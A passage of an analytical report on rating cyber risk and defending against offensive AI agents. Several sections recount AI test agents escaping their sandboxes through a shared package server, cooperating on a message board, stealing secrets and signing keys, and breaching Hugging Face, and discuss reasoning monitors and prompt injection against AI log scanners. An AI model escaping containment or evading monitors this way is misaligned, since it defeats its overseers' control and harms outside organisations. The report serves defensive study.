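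FIRST recommends checking that a protection works before lowering a severity score because of it. But a protection can pass that check and still fail to stop an intruder once they have the right credential.

CISA's question about public exposure has a similar effect with bigger consequences, because the answer can change a patching deadline from days to months. This is probably still the right choice for agencies with limited staff, since most attackers start outside the network. But it lets internal flaws accumulate, and an AI agent that gets in will find many of them unpatched.

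### Forecasts made from past attacks

EPSS is trained on observed exploitation, most of it by attackers with limited time. A flaw may therefore have a low score only because it was too awkward, or present on too few machines, to be worth a person's effort, which makes a low score a poor guide to what agents will exploit.

Defenders of EPSS can reasonably reply that its scores adjust when attackers turn to a new class of flaw. The security company CrowdStrike explains that the model's makers regularly retrain it on records of real exploit attempts. But the scores adjust only after some of the organisations that contribute data have been attacked, and only if the attacks show up in their records. The catalogue has the same delay by design. CISA reported in 2021 that attackers had used 42 per cent of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, so for many flaws a forecast based on past attacks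 could not have come in time.

CISA's answers to one of its four questions, whether an attacker can automate every step, are also likely to go out of date quickly. They used to depend on whether someone could write a script for the attack, but systems such as exploit_agent can now write some exploits themselves. As agents improve, more of the answers should change to yes, and CISA will have to keep revising them.

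There is still little evidence that agents have changed which flaws attackers choose. Hultquist thought in November that they mostly go after known, unfixed issues, which EPSS and the catalogue are good at finding. The gap is a prediction for now. If it appears, attackers will exploit a rising share of published flaws, or there will be more exploitation of flaws that had very low scores the day before.

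EPSS also estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw somewhere, which is slightly different from what the defender of one network needs to know. An intruder already inside that network and looking for a way to the next machine cares about the chance that the flaw works there, which could be close to 100 per cent even if its EPSS score is 0.1.

### Why teams use scores anyway

The first argument for severity scores is that attackers exploit few of the vulnerabilities that are published. Empirical Security puts the share ever exploited at about 1 in 40. CISA put it below 4 per cent in 2021, and Splunk's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* gives a range of 2 to 7 per cent. The estimates depend heavily on what counts as "exploited". One in 40 of 318,000 published vulnerabilities is about 8,000, yet Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported signs of exploitation for 12,000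 in a single month. On any of these counts, well over 90 per cent of published vulnerabilities have never been exploited.

Teams also fix only a fraction of the vulnerabilities they find, which Splunk's *What is EPSS?* puts at 5 to 20 per cent. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the share of tracked vulnerabilities that organisations had fully fixed was down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing, but by either measure most flaws remain open. The number of known flaws is also growing, partly because AI finds them faster. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting of new vulnerabilities, told SecurityBrief that the problem for defenders is no longer discovery but "the capacity to verify, coordinate, and prioritize".

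Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, of which attackers will use 25, and has time to fix 100. Picking at random would catch two or three of the 25. Empirical Security says that more than half of all CVEs score 7 or above on CVSS, so suppose 500 of the company's flaws do, including all 25 that attackers will use. Fixing 100 of those 500 at random would catch about five, which is twice as many but still poor. A perfect forecast would catch all 25 and leave three-quarters of the team's time free. EPSS falls somewhere between the two, and even a moderately good forecast saves a great deal of work.

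This is a strong argument for ranking software flaws by score, and agents make it stronger because they can try every known exploit against every exposed machine. But the ranked list is still incomplete. The booking company's old deployment key would never appear among the 1,000 open flaws, however good the forecast became, because the key is not a software flaw.

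## Rating risk by path instead of by weakness

The booking company's old deployment key has no score, so to rate it an analyst has to start from the customer database and work out what leads there.

### The procedure

David Mytton sketches a review of this kind in his column for SC Media. The reviewer starts from an action that would do real damage, such as a payment or a theft of credentials, and works back through the trust boundaries that were supposed to prevent it. The reviewer then follows the path forwards to see what an intruder could reach if the first boundary failed. Adding estimates and repairs to Mytton's outline gives a procedure with seven steps:

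1. Choose the few outcomes that would hurt most.
2. Work back from each outcome, asking at every boundary what an intruder would need to get across.
3. Add credentials and permissions to the attack graph.
4. Estimate the chance that a particular attacker would get through each link.
5. Find the choke points.
6. Remove the choke point that is cheapest to remove.
7. Check that the path has gone, and repeat the exercise when the network changes.

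Starting from outcomes keeps the work manageable, because a company with thousands of flaws may have only a few losses it must prevent. It can also reveal that one weakness leads to several of those losses. A thief with the old deployment key could send altered software to every hotel as well as copy the database.

Working back through the boundaries sometimes shows that one of them provides no real protection. Mytton's example is SharedRoot, an attack on Claude Cowork, an AI agent that works on the user's computer from inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine had read and write access to every file on the user's Mac, so an intruder who used a Linux flaw to become administrator inside it could reach those files without having to escape it.

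For each credential, the analyst should record where copies exist, which systems accept it and what access it gives on each. Most of this information has to come from people and settings files.

The estimates are the hardest part. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took some of them from CVSS. It converted the CVSS rating of an attack's complexity into a chance of success: 0.9 for low complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.2 for high. For links that depend on people, it proposed asking administrators multiple-choice questions, such as how likely staff were to visit a malicious website.

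In one of Singhal and Ou's examples, an attacker has to break into a web server (probability 0.2) and then into the database server behind it (0.6), so the chance of doing both is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The database flaw has a CVSS score of 8.5, but they conclude that it may add little risk because an attacker would struggle to reach it.

### The booking company in numbers

An attacker can get into the booking company through the flawed file converter or the contractor's login. Both lead to the service token, and the path is the same from there. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance that an attacker who reaches a link gets through it.

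| Link | One skilled person | Agents that retry and share |
|---|---|---|
| Get the token through the converter | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Get the token through the contractor's login and the setup guide | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open the build cache with the token | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Find the old deployment key in the cache | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reach the customer database with the key | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A person who tries both ways in fails to get the token only if both fail, so the chance of getting it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.6. The chance that all three later links then work is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32, so the chance of reaching the database is 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19.

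Adding the probabilities of the separate paths, 0.16 + 0.064, gives about 0.22, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both ways in would have worked. The error grows with the number of paths. Ten ways in as good as the converter would give a total of 1.6, which is impossible for a probability. Singhal and Ou warn that paths through a network depend on one another, so the calculation has to follow the graph and count each shared link once.

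Suppose the company considers four repairs:

| Repair | Remaining chance, one skilled person | Remaining chance, agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Repair the converter | 0.064 | 0.15 |
| Remove the token from the setup guide | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Limit the token to the converter's own folder | 0 on known paths | 0 on known paths |
| Cancel the old deployment key | 0 on known paths | 0 on known paths |

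A team that worked from scores would repair the converter, which would cut a skilled person's chance of success by two-thirds. Cancelling the key would take a few minutes and cut that chance to zero on every known path.

The agents' column describes the same network with the same weaknesses. The group's chance of getting through the converter and each later link rises to 0.9, because agents can retry after a failure and use one another's successes, as in the earlier calculation with a hundred agents. At least one of four independent tries at a link with a chance of 0.5 would succeed 94 per cent of the time, so 0.9 is cautious and leaves some room for agents that fail in the same way. The contractor's login stays at 0.2, assuming her employer locks the account after a few wrong guesses.

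The chance of getting the token is now 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92. The chance of completing all three later links is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the chance of completing the whole path is 0.67. If the company then repaired only the converter, agents would still have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the database, not far below the 19 per cent that a skilled person had before any repair.

These figures don't describe a real company, but they show that two analysts with identical findings could rate the risk at 0.19 and 0.67 and both calculate correctly, because they assumed different attackers. The rating therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and an analyst who doesn't state that budget has probably assumed a human attacker with limited time.

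A long path also gives less protection against agents that can keep retrying. Singhal and Ou call it intuitive that a longer path means a lower risk, but the risk also depends on the chance of success at each step. An attacker has a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through eight steps if the chance at each is 0.5, and a 43 per cent chance if it is 0.9. In their example of the database behind the web server, if repeated tries raised the chance of breaking into the web server from 0.2 to 0.9, the chance of reaching the database would rise from 0.12 to 0.54, and the database flaw would deserve attention again. An analyst who uses paths to lower a flaw's priority should check that the priority would still be low if the attacker could retry.

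### What the attacker can spend

*Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (2017), a mathematical study of well-funded groups that attack a target over a long time, proves that an organisation's risk rises with the attacker's budget per unit of time. In its model, a machine is more likely to be under the attacker's control when more effort is aimed at it and when more of its neighbours have already been compromised. The proof takes any way of spending a small budget and scales it up in proportion to a larger one. The result is unsurprising because the model already assumes that more effort makes compromise more likely. It is harder to determine how much risk a given budget creates.

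Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for AI agents in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. The Princeton-led team objected that most tests evaluate an agent as its developer supplies it, whereas an attacker would improve it first. They proposed rating an agent by how much an adversary could improve it with a fixed computing budget and no outside expertise.

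They tested five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at the same task;
- allowing more steps within each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after reading a failed attempt;
- training the model further on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the sequence of steps it works through.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone could download. It solved 58 per cent of 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students at the first attempt. Wei and colleagues used eight hours on one high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, to raise that rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, which would put it above 80 per cent. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Further training also helped, even with only 33 successful attempts to learn from, but too much of it made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped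 less.

The size of the gain was measured with an old model on easy puzzles, so it shouldn't be used in risk calculations. The distinction Wei and colleagues draw between two kinds of target is more durable. Some targets can be reset. An attacker with a copy of a program can attack it a thousand times, starting afresh each time. Other targets change in response to an attempt, as when a login page locks an account or a system blocks the attacker's address. More attempts help mainly with targets that reset. For the others, an attacker has to practise elsewhere and then succeed on more or less the first try.

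An analyst can check whether anything limits the number of tries at each link in a graph. A link deserves a low estimate against agents only if something does. If the booking company's converter is a public program, attackers can practise on their own copy and the company will see only the attempt that works. Once the attackers have copied the build cache, they can search the files for as long as they like. The contractor's login keeps a record of failed guesses, which is why its estimate stayed at 0.2.

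Wei and colleagues also recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and show that the results have levelled off. Otherwise a measured success rate is only a lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success against cost, counting a puzzle as solved at a given budget only if the agent solved it within that budget. Attack agents' success climbed steadily as they spent more. When agents instead investigated records of an intrusion, as a defender would, the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls. If this holds outside these tests, defenders can't count on matching an attacker's extra spending by spending more on their own investigating agents.

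A company could take a similar approach and rate each path at two or three attacker budgets, such as a skilled person working for a week, one agent with $168 (the cost of a typical run on AISI's hardest range), and a large group of agents running for several days. It can postpone fixing paths that are low risk at every budget, but not those that are low risk only against the skilled person.

The budget also affects how many attackers try. The booking company's figures are the chances that an attack succeeds once somebody tries it. If a skilled person has a 5 per cent chance of targeting the company in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.05 × 0.19, or about 1 per cent. If agents make attacks so cheap that the chance of an attempt rises to 50 per cent, the yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 34 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the higher chance of an attempt, which an analyst looking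 only at the network would miss.

### Where the numbers mislead

Multiplying the estimates for the links gives the right answer if each estimate is the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier links will pass that one. Analysts tend to estimate each link separately, with an average attacker in mind. But an attacker who gets through the converter is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to find the key. In the extreme case, anyone who could pass the hardest link would also pass all the others, and the booking company's risk would be 0.5, the chance of passing that link, rather than 0.19.

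The estimates are also less precise than they look. If every figure in the skilled person's column were 0.1 too high, the true risk would be 0.09, and if every figure were 0.1 too low, it would be 0.35. Errors of that size are common in guesses about human behaviour, so a report to the company's directors should be no more precise than "roughly one in five", and should preferably give the range.

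The choice of repair depends much less on the estimates than the rating does. Cancelling the old key is better than repairing the converter whatever the figures are, provided that the contractor path has some chance of working. This is the best argument for doing the calculation even with poor estimates. The analyst can change each figure by a plausible amount and see whether the preferred repair changes. If it does, that figure is worth investigating. The company can easily replace some estimates with facts, for example by trying the old key to see whether it still works.

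An attack graph also goes out of date. OpenAI observes that security gaps often appear through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, a developer at the booking company might copy a newer deployment key into the cache a month after somebody cancelled the old one, and the existing graph would still show no path. OpenAI recommends that companies name the guarantees that matter most and have their own AI agents continuously try to break them. This is sensible advice, though OpenAI sells such agents. The tests also need limits, because an agent running them on a company's live systems can damage those systems.

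The graph contains only known weaknesses. After the company cancels the key, shortening the entry "0 on known paths" to "0" would ignore any paths that use unknown weaknesses.

### Counting the flaws nobody has found

The k-zero-day measure includes unknown flaws without guessing where they are. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed it and developed it in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013). They assume that every service that accepts connections has an undiscovered flaw. To use one, an attacker needs only a connection to the service and sufficient rights on the machine they connect from. For a given asset, k is the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach it.

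In symbols, k(a) = min d(q), where a is the asset, q is any sequence of attack steps that ends at a, and d(q) is the number of distinct unknown flaws in that sequence. Steps that rely on known weaknesses add nothing. Two machines that run the same service together add only one flaw to the count, because an attacker who can break into one can break into the other.

The opening example has two machines behind a firewall. Outsiders can reach the web and remote-login services on the first machine, which can reach the remote-login service on the second. None of the services has a known flaw, so neither a vulnerability scan nor an ordinary attack graph would find anything wrong. But one unknown flaw in the remote-login service would let an attacker take over the first machine and then the second, so k, the number of different unknown flaws the attacker needs, is 1. If the administrator allows only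 chosen addresses to use remote login on the first machine, the attacker needs two different flaws and k is 2, though the scan and the ordinary attack graph would show both setups as equally safe.

It also gives some unexpected results. In one invented network, patching a known flaw on a file server leaves k unchanged because the shortest attack doesn't need that flaw. In another, k is 2 before a company backs up an important server. Putting the backup beside the original leaves k at 2, putting it in a badly chosen part of the network lowers k to 1, and putting it in a well-chosen part raises k to 3, since the attacker now has to destroy both copies.

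Wang and colleagues also calculate how much k would rise if the defender removed a single condition, such as a service or a connection. They call this conditional safety. If every attack needs the condition, it is a choke point, and removing it makes k infinite. Removing other conditions raises k by one or not at all, so the method can also rank repairs that don't cut every path.

Finding the exact value of k is generally impractical for large networks. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, adds that the original method assumes a complete attack graph already exists. However, checking whether k is above a small fixed number takes far less work. The measure is probably most useful for finding which of a company's assets an attacker could reach by exploiting a single unknown flaw.

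That question would have been useful at OpenAI in July. One unknown flaw in the package server was enough to reach the internet, so k was 1. It was still 1 after OpenAI rebuilt the server, because the measure assumes there is always another unknown flaw, and in this case there was one.

A larger k is more reassuring because an attacker is unlikely to have several unknown flaws at once that all work on the same network. Wang and colleagues note that the chance falls exponentially if the flaws are independent, but their measure doesn't assume a particular probability. The table shows what happens to this argument as new flaws become easier to find. Each row assumes a different chance that the attacker has, or can find, any given flaw needed.

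| Chance per flaw | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k needed to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 66 |

Requiring an attacker to find one more flaw cuts the risk by 95% when flaws are rare, but by only 10% when the attacker can nearly always find one. No real network could require 66 flaws. Wang and colleagues wrote that defenders need a larger k, the number of unknown flaws an attack must use, when more unknown flaws are available. Well-funded attackers could already manage a k of 4 before AI agents. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days to spread.

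The July agents needed at most three unknown flaws to get from their sandboxes to Hugging Face's source code, one in the package server and two in dataset processing. They had used all of them within about four days of regaining internet access. The reasoning behind k also depends on one attacker holding all the flaws, but the July agents pooled theirs on the message board, so the group could use a combination of flaws that no single agent had discovered.

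Some flaws are still hard to find or exploit, as the day of failed attempts at the East Asian universities shows. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that all unknown flaws are equally likely, and suggest giving them different weights. This matters more when agents are cheap to run. A service that experts and agents have searched for months may still be a serious obstacle, while a program that the company wrote for itself and never tested may barely be one. Two networks with the same k can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to break into.

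The measure also doesn't account for how an attacker gets a credential. At the booking company, k is 0 as long as the converter has a known flaw. If the analyst assumes that somebody might steal the contractor's login, k is still 0 after the repair and rises to at least 1 only when the company cuts the paths further along. So k and the path calculation identify the same repair as the one that matters. But if the analyst leaves out stolen logins, k will be too high. Wang and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that every machine already has a hostile insider, because the analyst will then conclude that nothing is safe and learn nothing about what to repair.

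### Testing paths against scores

Ranking repairs by path makes sense in theory, but that doesn't show that it prevents more break-ins than ranking by score. A direct test would need similar networks, some repaired in order of score and others in order of path, facing the same attackers. Wang and colleagues explain that such tests are difficult because researchers need records of real attacks together with details of the victims' machines, firewalls and accounts, and companies rarely release both. They hadn't tried their own measure on a working network. The Heat-ray study favoured analysing the graph as a whole over using simple rules about accounts, not over ranking by score.

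In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) recorded how long 34 successful attacks took at an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They compared those times with the ratings produced by 18 ways of combining CVSS scores for a whole system, and concluded that CVSS data alone did not accurately portray how long a system would hold out. Ratings that used more of the data did better, and those that considered all of a system's flaws were more promising than those based only on its worst flaw.

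This is evidence against judging a system by its highest score, but the study didn't compare the scores with attack graphs, so it doesn't support using attack graphs instead. The attackers were people at an exercise, and 34 attacks is a small sample for telling 18 ratings apart.

Until better tests exist, the staff time each method takes is a reasonable guide to how much to use it. Every published flaw already has a score, so a company can use scores on thousands of flaws each month. A path review takes someone days, mostly spent finding out where credentials are and what they open. The booking company has time for one review for its customer database and another for its software releases, and either would have found the old key.

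## Layered controls and detection against agents that persist and cooperate

A path review removes the routes that an analyst can find. An organisation depends on several controls to block the remaining routes, and on somebody noticing the intruder in time. OpenAI recommends covering every security goal with "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Controls are independent when no single cause makes them fail together, and most of the benefit of layers comes from that independence.

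### Three layers and one shared part

Suppose three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of attacks get past all three. Now suppose all three rely on one component, such as a login server, which fails 5 per cent of the time and opens every layer when it does. The share of attacks that get through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, roughly 50 times as much.

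| Arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared component that fails 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that also relies on the component | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that doesn't rely on it | 0.5% |

A company therefore gains little from buying another security product if it manages all of them from one administrator account.

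OpenAI's test environment nominally had several layers of control, but the package server supplied software, carried the agents' messages and gave them a way out to the internet, so the layers shared one component. From 9 July, agents also worked on making the server store their own program under the name of one that the tests trusted, and they succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that any other job ran the program.

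OpenAI's repairs in early July all protected this one server, so they stopped helping once agents found another flaw in it. Getting past a separate firewall that let the server connect only to a short list of package sites would have required a different kind of flaw. OpenAI has since added independent firewall controls and rules that stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

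An analyst can check whether two layers are independent by looking for a single password, administrator account, machine, product or supplier that would open both. The same check applies to monitoring. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for its security monitoring tool, so an intruder who had got past the preventive controls might have been able to interfere with detection too. CISA now tells organisations to keep their logs on a separate, tamper-resistant platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

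### Getting past layers one at a time

The figure of 0.1 per cent applies only if an attacker has to beat all three layers in one go. OpenAI assumes this when it argues that a group of agents must get round the full set of controls "simultaneously". The July agents mostly didn't have to, because once one of them had a credential or a foothold, others could start from there.

If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of three layers and must start over after every failure, getting through all three takes about 1,110 tries on average. An attacker who keeps each gain needs only 30, ten for each layer. Adding layers multiplies the attacker's work only if something takes away the intruder's gains between tries, so a defender who can't detect and remove intruders is much less protected than the first calculation suggests.

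### Friction and hard barriers

A friction control makes an attack slow or tedious, whereas a hard barrier stops it however often someone tries, unless the barrier has a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) argues that language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, so defences that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries".

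When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong, but turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 publicly known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked usable and built working attacks from more than half of them. The two attacks described in detail each took under a day, and one cost less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000. An organisation that delays its updates is relying on attacks being slow or difficult to build.

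Other common defences are mostly easy to place:

| Defence | Type | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted addresses and forgotten services | Friction | An agent that looks everywhere |
| Secret source code | Friction | A model that reconstructs the code from the finished program, as Mythos Preview did |
| Tests that tell people from bots, and limits on new accounts | Friction | Patience, or a better agent |
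| Limits on login attempts | Friction, but close to a barrier if the password is long and random | A stolen password |
| Login with a physical key or passkey | Hard barrier against stolen passwords | Theft of the proof of identity that a computer stores after login |
| A permission that nobody granted | Hard barrier | A flaw in the system that checks permissions |
| No network connection | Hard barrier | A shared service that both sides can reach |
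| A cancelled credential | Hard barrier | A stolen signing key that can make new ones |

Carlini and colleagues give kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) as an example of a hard barrier. It shuffles where the core of an operating system keeps its code and data in memory, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know where to aim. In the same write-up, though, the model got past KASLR by finding another flaw that revealed the layout. KASLR still fits the definition, because an attacker needs a flaw and can't simply keep trying. But if agents can find such flaws cheaply, how well a software barrier holds also depends on the attacker's time and money. Cancelling the booking company's old deployment key would create a stronger barrier, because a key that no system accepts has no flaw to find.

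The same tests also support layering. The model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's defence in depth, meaning several protections against the same danger. The model succeeded on Linux only when it started from an ordinary account on the machine, where it built nearly a dozen attacks that each combined two, three or four flaws. These results are for one model in April, and later models may do better.

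The blog post *mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, from the security company TrustedSec, gives reasons to doubt that defences based on friction are obsolete. It recalls earlier waves of attacks, such as the rented kits that broke into browsers, and argues that each receded once changes in architecture made that kind of attack less economical. Some changes removed the target, as when browser plug-ins such as Flash disappeared, while others, including a Windows relative of KASLR, made the target harder to exploit. On this view, a defence can work without being impassable, as long as beating it costs more than the attacker stands to gain.

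TrustedSec's history is persuasive, but its argument depends on the price of an attack, which agents reduce. An exploit that costs $2,000 to write isn't worth writing for one accounting firm's records, but its owner can use it on every firm that hasn't installed the patch. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay on Schneier's website, notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. It adds that another company, Aisle, reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, so defenders can't dismiss the results as advertising for one product.

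Friction is still useful for delaying attackers. The agents at the East Asian universities tried over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords in a little more than six hours. If the login page had accepted only ten guesses an hour in total, the same guesses would have taken 125 days. That limit would also have locked out staff who mistyped their passwords, so a real one would have to be looser. The delay helps only if someone notices the guessing and responds.

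### Three alerts about one server

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert about scanning inside the research environment to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and they let the run continue. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, they found that agents had administrator access to it. They took the server offline, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

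Each decision is understandable on its own, since a hacking test ought to produce suspicious traffic and a compromised server needs repair. Taken together, the signals meant that agents in separate tests were cooperating, were looking for a way out and could seize administrator rights. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognize the message board's significance at the time. The auditor made much the same mistake by grading the accounting firm's weaknesses one by one.

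Linking alerts can greatly strengthen the evidence of a break-in. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody has broken into a server, and that several kinds of alert are each ten times as likely during a break-in as at other times. After one such alert, the chance of a break-in is still only about 1 per cent, so an analyst who dismisses it will usually be right. After two kinds of alert it is about 9 per cent, and after three about 50 per cent. As with layers, this works only if the alerts are independent, since three alerts caused by the same faulty backup program give little more evidence than one.

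Alerts can be linked only if they have something in common. Those of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned the package server or accounts associated with it, so sorting past alerts by server would have put them next to each other. The alert that finally exposed the agents came 54 days after the first sightings in late May, so an organisation that deletes its logs after a month would have lost the earliest records. All three alerts came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI doesn't say that this slowed anyone.

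OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were, and OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in the same weeks. Still, people saw the agents out of bounds in May and June and decided the work could continue. The alerts lend some support to Bernard Montel of Tenable, quoted in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, who calls the label "rogue" for such agents "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

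OpenAI now has AI systems read its models' written reasoning, and it says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The monitoring also works only on an organisation's own agents, because the victim of an outside attack sees the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

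### AI in the defenders' hands

Hugging Face uses language models to separate security alerts from daily noise, and it credits the correlation between several signals with exposing the intrusion. This is the best evidence that linking weak signals works against agents. It was too slow to prevent the breach, and the agents were still copying source code about 33 hours after they ran their first commands on a worker. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

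The company then needed to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also avoided sending stolen credentials to an outside provider.

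The attackers' models had been running without such filters, but Hugging Face doesn't treat the episode as an argument against them. It advises that before an incident, organisations choose and test a capable model they can run in-house. Relying on one provider's model for detection, investigation and repair again creates a shared component, because a single refusal or outage could disable all three.

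GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated company network, so a defender may not need a model as good as the attacker's to interpret the logs. However, models that read logs are vulnerable because intruders write some of the text in them, and criminals have already tried prompt injection against AI security scanners. A sensible precaution is to let the model rank and summarise alerts but not close them.

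### Removing an intruder whose findings remain

Containment has to remove the intruder's gains as well as its programs, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the intruder's programs and cut their outgoing connections. An intruder that is still inside can read new credentials as they arrive.
2. Copy the evidence, including the contents of shared storage, before deleting anything.
3. Replace credentials, beginning with signing keys and any others that can create more credentials.
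4. Search and empty every store that more than one job can write to, including accounts the intruder used at other companies.
5. Rebuild the affected machines from clean sources.
6. Try the old credentials to confirm that nothing accepts them any more.

OpenAI did several of these things on 5 and 6 July, but agents broke into the rebuilt server too and stole its signing key. In the fuller clean-up from 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from its research jobs and required each job to run inside a small virtual machine. It removed the agents' public files from the outside account and the stores on its own network. It later moved the saved copies of the research model to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, and then began replacing others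 as a precaution.

The speed of a response matters as much as its order. On 19 July, most of the serious damage to OpenAI's own systems came after the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had read the 956 secrets, by 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

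Florian Roth of Nextron Systems describes the same gap in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). "An alert can arrive in seconds," he says, but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. Under its new rule for reasoning monitors, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A rule like that would have stopped the runs of 19 July by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on ending test runs automatically when nobody responds.

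Pausing a system on suspicion is less disruptive for a research test than for a hospital or a payment system, so each organisation has to decide beforehand which systems on-call staff may switch off without asking. CISA recommends naming the people authorised to contain an attack, and *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents this as a main theme of the agency's new guidance. Credentials that expire within an hour also help because nobody has to remember to replace them, but attackers can still use them before they expire. MeriTalk reports that Elastic's research found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

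### OpenAI's remedies and official guidance

Governments began to give similar advice in the autumn of 2026. In October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by an organisation's own agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The UK's NCSC issued an eight-point plan against outside attackers on 24 November (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) on 30 November. The next day, the FBI began promoting its own six-step approach, Countershift (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

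| Aim | OpenAI | CISA | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | Approved destinations only; no internet access, even indirect, for high-risk jobs | Fewer systems open to the internet | Services open only to staff and partners where possible |
| Least privilege | Tighter access to supporting services | Minimum permissions; login that resists phishing | Strong login and access controls |
| Segmentation | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network isolation | Divided networks | "Assume breach" |
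| Repair | AI models that search for flaws | Prompt updates, with the riskiest flaws first | Repair of flaws and faulty settings on exposed systems |
| Detection | Common monitoring, tripwires, reading of models' reasoning | Central logs; watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools | Wide logging; false credentials as tripwires |
| Testing | Continuous attacks by its own AI agents | Practised response plans | Regular probing of exposed systems |

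The lists overlap heavily, although OpenAI mostly aims to contain its own agents and the agencies aim to keep out intruders. They differ mainly on using AI for defence. OpenAI wants organisations to adopt more of it now, while the NCSC expects it to become the best answer eventually but says such programmes will take time to mature and basic security should come first.

For most organisations the NCSC's order is probably right, because current attackers mostly use default passwords, leaked credentials and faulty settings. The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some have knocked services offline or breached systems, but the agency found nothing new in the flaws they exploited. CISA likewise says that the new tools don't change which vulnerabilities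 attackers target, though this doesn't always hold, since agents running on Cairn, one of the tools it names, used a zero-day to break into a university.

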